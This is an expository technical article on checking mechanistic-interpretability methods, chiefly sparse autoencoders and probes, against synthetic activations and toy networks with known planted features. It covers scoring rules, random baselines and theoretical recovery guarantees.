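# Testing geometry-detection methods on toy models with planted structure

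## What geometry-detection methods look for and why known answers are needed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by examining the numbers inside it. A network processes an input in stages, called layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for that input, called the activation. Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so recording one layer's activations for many inputs gives a cloud of points. Geometry-detection methods look for shapes in this cloud, such as a line along which the sentiment of film reviews varies, a ring of weekdays, or a branching arrangement of animal categories. Researchers hope these shapes show how the network stores what it has extracted from its input.

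Researchers can't easily check whether a method finds the shapes actually present in a real network, because nobody knows what those shapes are. They therefore also test the methods on artificial cases in which they planted the structure themselves.

### Features, directions and superposition

Researchers use the word *feature* loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists linear directions, the units of a learned dictionary and the components of a circuit among the things called features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and leans towards one without committing to it. For testing a method, it is useful to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction or a low-dimensional shape in activation space. For example, "is written in French" might be a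 feature. A method returns only candidates for these features, and the candidates can be wrong.

Most methods start from the idea that features are directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Feature number $i$ has a direction $f_i$ and, on a given input, a value $a_i$ (zero when the property is absent). The activation $x$ is then the sum

$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m .$$

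The familiar example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. They argue that the weak version is hard to falsify, because support for one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

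A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than $n$ features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every active feature that overlaps with it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, two overlapping features are seldom active together and the interference does little harm.

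*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which a single number, $x = a_1 - a_2$, stores two on/off features that are each active independently with probability $p$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, recovers $a_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $a_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This readout fails only when both features are active, because then $x = 0$ and both look absent, which happens with probability $p^2$. It explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$, while the best linear readout explains 50% however small $p$ is. So two rarely active features can share one dimension almost without loss, and a poor linear readout does not prove that a feature is missing.

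### Features that are shapes

Some properties fit badly on a line. Weekdays repeat in a cycle, for example, so a network might place them on a circle. A circle needs two perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the value at angle $\theta$ sits at $\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2$. The single number $\theta$ fixes a position on the circle, even though the circle spans a two-dimensional plane.

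Researchers call such a shape a *manifold*, meaning a low-dimensional, usually curved shape along which a feature's value varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption but concede that for real activations the name is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each active feature. The sum of directions above is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

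A two-dimensional arrangement is not always a single feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it is neither a sum of two statistically independent features nor a sum of two features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each fails because an input names one breed at a time. A circle passes because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves only two possible values for the other, whichever way the axes are rotated. Engels and colleagues reported circles of weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, though other researchers dispute whether such a circle is one feature or a by-product of several correlated ones.

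### How a probe and a sparse autoencoder work

To build a probe, the researcher first chooses a property, then collects activations, labels each with the property's value, and fits a simple model that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe predicts $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs held back from training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that high accuracy is usually taken to mean that the information is there and easy to extract, and low accuracy that it is not there. The two-features-in-one-number example shows that a probe can have low accuracy even when the information is there. High accuracy is better evidence that the information is there, although the network may not use it.

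A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions that it picks from a large learned set. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of mostly zero values, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

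Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term sums the latent values, which penalises using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The average number of active latents is called L0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

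Users of SAEs hope that the latents' directions will line up with the network's feature directions. This is an assumption, because the loss measures only how accurately and how sparsely the SAE reconstructs the activations. Each latent also contributes a non-negative multiple of one fixed direction, which suits a feature that is a direction, but a circle takes at least several latents. Some researchers therefore group latents after training. Others build the groups in from the start. For example, the basic unit of the block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) is a small set of directions that switch on together.

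### Why a good score or a striking plot is not enough

The usual score for an SAE is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether this score shows that an SAE has found the right features. They generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. BatchTopK, a popular SAE design, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a latent pointing nearly the same way (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions on the same data, so it was possible to find them. On a real network, a researcher could have computed the explained variance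 but not the share of directions recovered, because the true directions are unknown.

Plots carry a similar risk. To look at a cloud with thousands of dimensions, researchers usually project it onto the few directions in which it varies most, a technique called principal component analysis (PCA). *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) discusses "phantom oscillations", sine-wave patterns that appear in such projections when the data contain no oscillation. Noise can produce them, and so can data that merely vary smoothly over time or space. Right angles can also mislead. Lee and colleagues recount that one line of work found perpendicular directions for unrelated concepts in a language model and took this as meaningful, until others pointed out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space.

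If changing a real network's activation along a supposed feature changes the output as predicted, that is good evidence that the intervention affects the network's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that researchers have identified the feature's direction. Shi and colleagues separate these two claims, and neither establishes the other. An edit can work even when the edited direction is a blend of two features or one piece of a larger shape.

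### Four ways to be wrong

A researcher who knows the correct answer can identify what kind of mistake a method made. The simplest kind is a miss, where a planted feature has no counterpart in the output. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features fire far more often than others, the SAEs found the frequent ones and missed nearly all of the rare ones.

A method can also split one feature into several, and on real networks this is very hard to distinguish from finding finer features that really exist. Shi and colleagues cite a language-model study in which a wider SAE replaced a latent for apostrophes with several latents for apostrophes in different contexts. The study describes these as finer units of meaning, and they may be. But another group planted two features, as two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, and found that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents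 achieved a lower SAE loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. The loss can therefore favour splitting even when there are no finer features to find. For curved features, the corresponding behaviour is tiling, in which many latents each cover part of one manifold.

Merging is the reverse, where one latent stands for two or more features, typically ones that often occur together. This may not be an error, because the network itself may have merged the features. An SAE that reproduces that merger describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the experimenter's list of features.

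The remaining mistake is false structure, where a method reports geometry that nobody planted. A version of this can occur with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech, but it also reached 71.2% on a control task that assigns each word a random label.

Some real failures fit more than one category. In absorption, a latent for a specific feature (say, the word "short") also takes on the direction of a more general feature ("starts with S"), and the general feature's latent does not fire on those inputs. This is a merger because the specific latent's direction combines two features, and also a miss because the general latent fails to fire where it should.

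### Synthetic activations and trained toy networks

Planted tests come in two kinds. In one, the experimenter generates synthetic activations from a formula, usually the sum of features given earlier plus some noise, without training a network. The experimenter chooses every direction or shape, how often and how strongly each feature fires, and which features occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) points out that scoring can then use both the true directions and the true feature values on each sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues that an SAE's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models.

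The recipes for generating the synthetic data differ. Korznikov and colleagues drew their directions independently at random and left out hierarchy and correlation between features, though firing rates varied widely in one of their two settings. The main SynthSAEBench model has 16,384 directions, some of them arranged in hierarchies, and includes correlated features and features that are much rarer than others. *Structuring Sparsity* mixes 64 single directions with 64 curved manifolds of seven types in a 128-dimensional space. In each case the planted structure is fully known, but only for the synthetic data. If real activations are not sparse sums of this sort, a good result may not carry over to them. A bad result is harder to excuse because the data already satisfies the method's assumptions, at least where the planted features are single directions.

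The other kind of test uses a trained toy network, a small network that learns from data with known features and arranges those features itself. In the version of Elhage and colleagues the input is a list $a$ of feature values, each of them zero with a chosen probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter activation and tries to rebuild it:

$$x = W a, \qquad a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} x + b).$$

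In one set-up, 20 features had to pass through 5 dimensions. The experimenter fixes the features, their sparsity, how much each counts in the loss, and the width of the bottleneck. Training determines the geometry, which includes pairs of features pointing in opposite directions and, in small cases, regular polygons. The experimenter can still read the geometry directly from $W$, because column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

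That convenience depends on the design. With a small network trained on the board game Othello, researchers know the full state of the board at every move but not how the network represents it. Lee and colleagues report that one group first guessed that the network represented discs as black or white, but linear probes trained to tell the two colors apart were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes trained to tell "my disc" from "your disc" reached 99%.

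Several kinds of evidence help assess these methods, and each can establish different things. Theoretical results give conditions under which a method, often an idealised version of it, must recover the planted structure. Tests on synthetic activations measure how often a method recovers, splits or merges planted structures when the data follow a stated recipe, while trained toy networks test it on geometry that arose through learning. Control experiments remove the structure, or leave it in place but unused, and check whether a method still reports it. Comparisons with language and vision models help show whether any of these results transfer. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about transfer from the beginning, calling it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

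## How a planted test is built and scored

An experimenter builds each synthetic activation by adding up the planted features that are active on that sample. With $S$ for the set of those features, the recipe is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i V_i + \varepsilon .$$

The matrix $V_i$ fixes the position of feature $i$. Its $k_i$ rows are perpendicular unit vectors in $d$-dimensional space. The numbers in $z_i$ are the feature's coordinates along those vectors on this sample, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A feature that is a single direction has $k_i = 1$, and the formula then reduces to the sum of directions given earlier. A circle has $k_i = 2$ and $z_i = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with a new angle $\theta$ on each sample.

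### Choices in the generator

Bhalla and colleagues plant eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They distinguish the number of parameters needed to specify a point on a shape from $k_i$, the number of dimensions the shape occupies. A helix, for example, has one parameter but occupies three dimensions. A larger $k_i$ usually makes the test harder, because an SAE needs more latents to span the shape.

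They also centre each shape on zero and rescale it to the same average size. Without this step, a spiral sheet with coordinates up to about 14 would dominate the reconstruction error, and an SAE could treat a circle of radius 0.5 as noise. After rescaling, however, the benchmark's six circles, which originally have radii from 0.5 to 3, all have radius 1 and differ only in orientation. The same happens to the spheres, flat disks and line segments, so the 48 planted shapes have at most 28 distinct geometries.

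To place a shape, the experimenter fills a matrix with random numbers and then makes its rows perpendicular and of unit length. The resulting orthonormal matrix, $V_i$, preserves lengths and angles, so a planted circle remains a circle in activation space. An arbitrary random matrix would stretch the circle into an ellipse, and the experimenter would then score the method against the wrong shape.

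How crowded the planted directions are matters more than where any one of them points. *SynthSAEBench* measures crowding by averaging each planted direction's largest absolute cosine with any other. Its main model, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, scores about 0.15. The 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used would score roughly 0.36, so their features have much closer neighbours. The benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues is less crowded than it looks, because its 48 shapes occupy 126 dimensions in total (counting one for a line segment), which just fits into the 128 available. The shapes' subspaces overlap at random angles, but one linear map could in principle still recover every shape's coordinates almost exactly. No linear map could do that for the 128 features that *Structuring Sparsity* places in 128 dimensions.

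The experimenter must also decide which features fire, and how often. Bhalla and colleagues activate exactly four shapes per sample, chosen uniformly. In Korznikov and colleagues' harder setting, firing probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, so a million samples contain about three examples of each of the rarest features.

*SynthSAEBench* draws a normally distributed number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.64 gives a firing rate of 5%. To make two features fire together more often than chance, it correlates their numbers, which leaves each feature's firing rate unchanged. Correlation makes the features harder to recover because a latent that blends their directions often reconstructs the data well. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, no method can separate them because the data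 contain only their sum.

When *SynthSAEBench* made firing strengths more variable, the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones better, but the SAEs became worse at detecting when a feature was active. The variation makes directions easier to distinguish and also produces weak firings that are hard to tell from interference.

Noise limits how much variance a reconstruction of the planted structure can explain. Suppose four shapes of unit size are active in 128 dimensions, and each dimension carries noise with standard deviation 0.1. The signal then has variance 4 and the noise 1.28, so a perfect recovery of the planted structure explains only 76% of the total variance. Bhalla and colleagues largely avoid this limit by using noise with standard deviation 0.00001, because they want to test how SAEs organise geometry, not how well they remove noise.

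Finally, the experimenter chooses what information to give the method. Korznikov and colleagues supplied the correct number of latents, but *SynthSAEBench* recommends 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. At that width, even an ideal SAE must leave most features without a latent of their own.

### Matching latents to planted directions

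The simplest recovery score takes each planted direction $f_i$ and finds the latent direction $w_j$ closest to it:

$$\text{best match}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, w_j) .$$

Korznikov and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.8 to this value. Nothing in the rule stops one latent from matching several features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular planted directions has a cosine of 0.71 with both, which is below 0.8. But if the two planted directions have a cosine of $c$ with each other, the halfway latent has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each, and this exceeds 0.8 once $c$ is above 0.28. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, nearly every one has a neighbour that close. A single blended latent can therefore count as two recoveries. (This could only inflate the count, so it can't explain why most of their SAEs recovered so little.)

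One-to-one matching removes the double counting. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with planted features so that the total similarity is as large as possible and no latent or feature appears twice. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average similarity over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert \cos(f_i, w_j) \rvert ,$$

with $L$ latents and $N$ planted features. Take two perpendicular features, one latent halfway between them, and another latent unrelated to either. Best-match scoring gives 0.71 for both features, while the MCC is 0.35, because the second feature has to make do with the unrelated latent.

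If there are fewer latents than features, MCC leaves the unmatched features out of its average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* constructs a "perfect oracle" from 4,096 of the 16,384 planted directions, and the oracle's MCC is 1 even though three quarters of the features have no latent.

The absolute value in the formula can also make the score misleading. If a network stores two features in opposite directions, a latent for the first has an absolute cosine of 1 with the second but can't represent it, because latent values are never negative. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sign of the cosine.

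### Checking when a latent fires

A latent can point the right way and still fire on the wrong inputs. To test this, *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

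Accuracy is a misleading score for rare features. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, a latent that never fires is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. A latent that fires on 2% of inputs, including every input where the feature is active, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

A latent can closely match a feature's direction and still fail to fire when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) on 22 features whose directions a dictionary had matched with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, the latents for 2 of these features never fired when the feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

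A control SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* separates the scores even more clearly. It keeps a trained SAE's encoder and shuffles the rows of its decoder, so each latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction. This ruins the reconstruction but leaves the MCC unchanged, because the set of directions is the same. If the researcher pairs latents with features by direction, F1 drops sharply because the paired latent now fires for the wrong feature. If the pairing uses firing patterns, F1 stays the same.

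The best setting for a method can also depend on the score used. In the same work, MCC stayed high as the number of active latents (L0) rose, while F1 on most SAE designs peaked and then declined. *SynthSAEBench* shows that F1 declines because more active latents lower precision, even though they raise recall. Tuning L0 for the best directions will therefore often lead to a different SAE than tuning it for the best detectors.

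### Scoring a shape

Cosine matching breaks down for a circle, because there is no single correct direction to compare with. Explained variance still works, but only for the activation as a whole:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2} .$$

It doesn't show whether a few latents represent the circle or many latents each represent a piece, so Bhalla and colleagues use a restricted version. They take the samples on which a given shape is active and the shape's true contribution to each sample, which the generator saved. They then choose $n$ latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction explains the most remaining variation in that contribution. Finally, they switch off all other latents and measure how well the chosen $n$ reconstruct the shape. With $n = 1$, this is the variance explained by the single best-matched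 latent.

Two ways of representing a circle show what the restricted score adds. In the compact solution, three latents point at 120-degree intervals and each point on the circle is a sum of the nearest two. In the tiled solution, twelve latents each cover a 30-degree arc and only one is active at a time. The variance explained by the best $n$ latents is as follows.

| Latents kept | Compact solution | Tiled solution |
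|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 12 | (only 3 exist) | 0.98 |

Total explained variance barely separates the two solutions, and the tiling has the better L0. The best single latent scores poorly in both, as it would in any solution, because one non-negative latent can explain at most a quarter of a centred circle's variance. Only the scores for two or three latents show the difference. F1 also underrates tiles that do their part perfectly. A tile that fires only when the circle is active has perfect precision, but its recall is one in twelve, so its F1 is 0.15.

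The table also shows that $n$ should go above $k_i$. Two directions span the circle's plane, but their non-negative combinations reach less than half of it, so an SAE needs three latents unless an offset helps. Bhalla and colleagues report $n$ up to $k_i + 2$, which allows for this.

They add two descriptive measures. Support size counts the latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points. Receptive-field spread is the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. A value near 0 indicates a local latent and a value near 1 a global one. The 10% cut-off needs care because each latent in the tiling above fires on only 8.3% of the circle, so the support size would be zero.

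The restricted score also requires choosing latents based on their true contributions, which nobody knows for a real network. A high score therefore shows that a suitable group of latents exists, but not that a researcher could have found it without knowing those contributions.

### The score that random latents get

With enough random latents, some will land near any planted direction by luck. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine $t$ between a random direction and a fixed one has a probability density proportional to $(1 - t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. For $d = 100$ this is a narrow bell around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that one random latent has a cosine above $t$. The best of $L$ independent latents stays below $t$ with probability

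$$\bigl(1 - q(t)\bigr)^{L} .$$

Setting this to one half with $L = 3{,}200$ gives $q(t) \approx 0.00022$, so $t \approx 0.344$. With random latents, half of all planted directions would therefore have a best cosine of at least 0.34, and the average best cosine would be about 0.35. An SAE that scores 0.35 in this setting does no better than random latents.

The threshold therefore decides almost everything near this level. With a threshold of 0.3, random latents would "recover" about 97% of the planted directions. At 0.4 they would recover about 5%, and at 0.5 about one in 6,000. The 0.8 used by Korznikov and colleagues is safely out of reach of luck in 100 dimensions, but it isn't safe everywhere:

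| Dimensions | Random latents | Median best cosine | Share of planted directions above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.78 | 43% |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.34 | practically none |
| 128 | 512 | 0.26 | practically none |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.13 | practically none |

The top row has the dimensions of the toy network by Elhage and colleagues. Random directions achieve 43% recovery there at a threshold of 0.8, so a method that did no better than chance could appear partly successful. Increasing the number of latents also raises the chance level, but slowly. With 320,000 random latents in 100 dimensions, the median best cosine would be 0.44.

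F1 also needs a baseline. The most frequent feature in *SynthSAEBench* has a base firing rate of 40%. At that rate, a latent that is always on has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.57 even though it detects nothing. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, the same latent has an F1 of 0.02.

Uniformly random latents are also the weakest reasonable baseline. Any trained SAE can learn where the data vary most, which may bring its latents closer to the planted directions without separating one feature from another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* therefore includes a random SAE adjusted to about the same L0 as the trained one. It also includes a perfect oracle, which should score highest and so can expose a faulty score. For example, a score based on removing spurious correlations ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

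### What a recovery percentage leaves out

The mean matched cosine doesn't determine how many planted features an SAE has recovered. For example, a mean of 0.7 could come from an SAE that matches every feature at 0.7, which recovers none of them at a threshold of 0.8, or from one that matches half the features perfectly and the other half at 0.4, which recovers 50%.

Shi and colleagues make this point about published figures. On the hierarchical data of *SynthSAEBench*, matched cosines run from 0.56 to 0.79, averaged over one-to-one matches, with fewer latents than features. Korznikov and colleagues report that between 7% and 43% of features were recovered when firing rates varied, using best matches and a threshold, with the correct number of latents and no hierarchy or correlation. The two ranges can't be converted into each other, and neither is a general recovery rate for SAEs. A recovery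 percentage can only be interpreted alongside its generator, matching rule and threshold.

Even a fully specified recovery score does not penalize false structure. Best-match scoring checks whether each planted feature has a latent nearby, so adding latents can raise the score but never lower it. The MCC leaves surplus latents unpaired and excludes them from the average. An SAE with a perfect latent for each of 100 planted features and 900 latents that match none of them would get a perfect score on both. Likewise, a method that reported all 48 planted shapes and another 50 that nobody planted would have perfect recovery.

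*SynthSAEBench* measures uniqueness, which is the number of different planted features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. This score penalises duplicates, but it doesn't detect latents that don't represent any planted feature, because even a meaningless latent has a nearest planted feature. If 4,096 random latents were each matched to the nearest of 16,384 planted features, uniqueness would be nearly 90%.

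To count false structure, a researcher has to score in the opposite direction, checking whether each latent or shape the method reports matches any planted feature better than chance. The false-discovery rate is the share of reported units with no such match. A blended latent complicates the count because it may lie fairly close to two real features and match neither. Whether it counts as a poor recovery or as false structure depends on the threshold. Data with no planted structure avoid that ambiguity, because any structure the method reports there is false.

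## Theory: when recovery of planted structure can be guaranteed

A recovery score can be low either because the activations don't contain enough information to single out the planted features, or because they do and the method failed to find those features. Theorems about sparse codes help tell these cases apart by giving conditions under which only one sparse solution fits the data.

### Coherence and unique codes

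The simplest version of the problem assumes that we know the dictionary, a matrix $D$ whose columns are the latents' directions, each of length 1. The task is to find the code $z$ that produced an activation $x = Dz$. When there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation. Sparse coding picks the one with the fewest non-zero values, which is informative only if no other code has as few.

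Whether there is depends on the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If a code has $k$ non-zero values, no other code with $k$ or fewer can produce the same activation as long as

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1} .$$

The proof is short. Suppose two codes with at most $k$ non-zero values each produce the same activation. Their difference $\delta$ has at most $2k$ non-zero values, and $D\delta = 0$. But expanding the squared length of $D\delta$ gives $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ plus cross terms, each multiplied by a cosine no larger than $\mu$, so

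$$\lVert D\delta \rVert^2 \ge \bigl(1 - (2k-1)\mu\bigr)\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2 .$$

If $\mu$ is below the limit, the right-hand side is positive unless $\delta = 0$, so the two codes must be the same.

The limit falls quickly as more latents become active, from 1/3 for two latents to 1/7 for four and 1/39 for twenty. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions has 130,816 pairs. By the cosine density given earlier, the largest absolute cosine among them has a median of about 0.39, and about 15 pairs exceed 1/3. For a dictionary like this, the theorem guarantees unique codes only when a single latent is active.

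Arranging the directions more carefully can lower coherence, but for $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions it can never be lower than $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$, which is 0.077 for 512 directions in 128 dimensions. So no dictionary of that size can meet the condition for more than seven active latents.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time, the coherence should be about 0.50, roughly twenty times the limit. A TopK SAE still recovered nearly all the directions. This is partly because coherence describes the worst pair in the dictionary, and most activations don't involve that pair. Theorems for random dictionaries have less strict conditions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites one from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing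 sparse signals from few measurements, in which the number of dimensions needed grows as $k \ln(n/k)$ for $k$ active features out of $n$. Here that is about 102 times an unspecified constant, and the data has 100 dimensions. These theorems also cover a different task, decoding one activation with a known dictionary, whereas the SAE had to learn the directions from many activations.

### The subspace-recovery theorem

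Bhalla and colleagues extend the classical result, which they take from work by Donoho and Elad and by Tropp in the early 2000s, to curved features. In their definition, an SAE captures a manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within $\varepsilon$. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional flat subspace, and some group of $k$ latents spans exactly that subspace.
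- The coherence of the whole dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$.
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most some small $\lambda$.

An idealised sparse decoder then captures the manifold at a precision proportional to $\lambda$. By the inequality above, if a code with at most $k$ active latents reconstructs a point to within $\lambda$, that code differs from the one that uses only the spanning group by at most $\lambda/\sqrt{1-(2k-1)\mu}$. For a circle ($k=2$), this bound is $1.2\lambda$ at a coherence of 0.1. It grows to $10\lambda$ at a coherence of 0.33, so the guarantee is already weak before it disappears at $1/3$.

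The sparse decoder is essential because, with 512 latents in 128 dimensions, some codes always reconstruct a point perfectly while using latents outside the group. Low reconstruction error alone therefore can't establish capture.

For a circle, the theorem requires a coherence below 1/3. Among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart and so have a cosine of at least 0.5, which means that at most two latents can lie in the circle's plane. Two are enough for the idealised decoder, which allows negative values, but not for a ReLU or TopK SAE. The compact solution described earlier, with three latents at 120-degree intervals, has a coherence of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Yet it reconstructs every point on the circle, and each point has only one non-negative code with at most two active latents.

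The same work has a larger gap between its theorem and its benchmark. The theorem covers inputs from a single manifold, while each benchmark sample is a sum of four shapes that together occupy ten or eleven dimensions on average. Applying the coherence argument to the sum would require a coherence of about 0.05, but the benchmark's SAEs have 512 latents in 128 dimensions, so any dictionary they learn has a coherence of at least 0.077. The theorem describes what successful capture would look like, but it can't be used to predict whether an SAE will achieve it on these samples.

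### From an idealised decoder to a trained encoder

Bhalla and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) as their idealised decoder. At each step, OMP picks the latent most closely aligned with what remains of the activation, refits all the chosen latents together, and subtracts the new fit from the activation. It stops when it has chosen $k$ latents. Under the coherence condition, these are the correct latents. A standard SAE encoder instead computes all the latent values at once, with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linearity.

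For example, take two perpendicular latents, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and a third, $d_3$, that has a cosine of 0.3 with both. The coherence is 0.3, low enough to guarantee that OMP recovers two active latents. Let the activation be $x = d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$. An encoder that measures alignment with each latent gets 1.0 for $d_1$, 0.2 for $d_2$ and 0.36 for $d_3$, so keeping the top two wrongly selects $d_3$ instead of $d_2$. OMP subtracts $d_1$ before measuring alignment again, gets 0.2 for $d_2$ and 0.06 for $d_3$, and correctly selects $d_2$. An encoder could learn weights that undo the overlap among only three latents, but with many more latents than dimensions, no matrix can undo all the overlaps at once.

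The amortisation gap is the loss of accuracy from using a learned, one-pass encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder consisting of a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity must leave a gap in settings where compressed sensing guarantees that the correct codes can be found.

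The gap can be large in practice. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) planted 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and generated noiseless activations from them, with positive and negative feature values. They trained several SAEs of each design from different random starts, matched the latents between runs, and measured the overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They then replaced each SAE's encoder with OMP and measured the overlap again.

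| SAE design | Overlap, trained encoder | Overlap, OMP | Cosine between matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| As above, with a coherence-like penalty and a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows the gap most clearly, because the runs learned nearly the same dictionary but their encoders used it differently. The penalty made almost no difference by itself, so the improvement in the last row comes from the five-step encoder. The ordinary TopK SAE did poorly partly because it had only one latent per planted direction, and it needs two for a feature that can be positive or negative.

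### How many latents a multi-dimensional feature takes

The theory so far assumes that a suitable dictionary exists. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ask how large that dictionary must be and whether the SAE's loss favours it.

Suppose a feature fills a region of a $k$-dimensional subspace at distance $t$ from zero, and at most $s$ latents may fire for it on any input. If $s \ge k$, then $k$ latents suffice to reconstruct it perfectly, as long as their values can be negative. If $s < k$, the number of latents needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is at least

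$$C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(k-s)/s} ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent the exact number is easy to find. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 16 directions, or 32 if values can't be negative. An error below 1% takes 158 or 315. Higher dimensions are much worse. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one latent may fire, by 4 if two may, and by 2 if three may.

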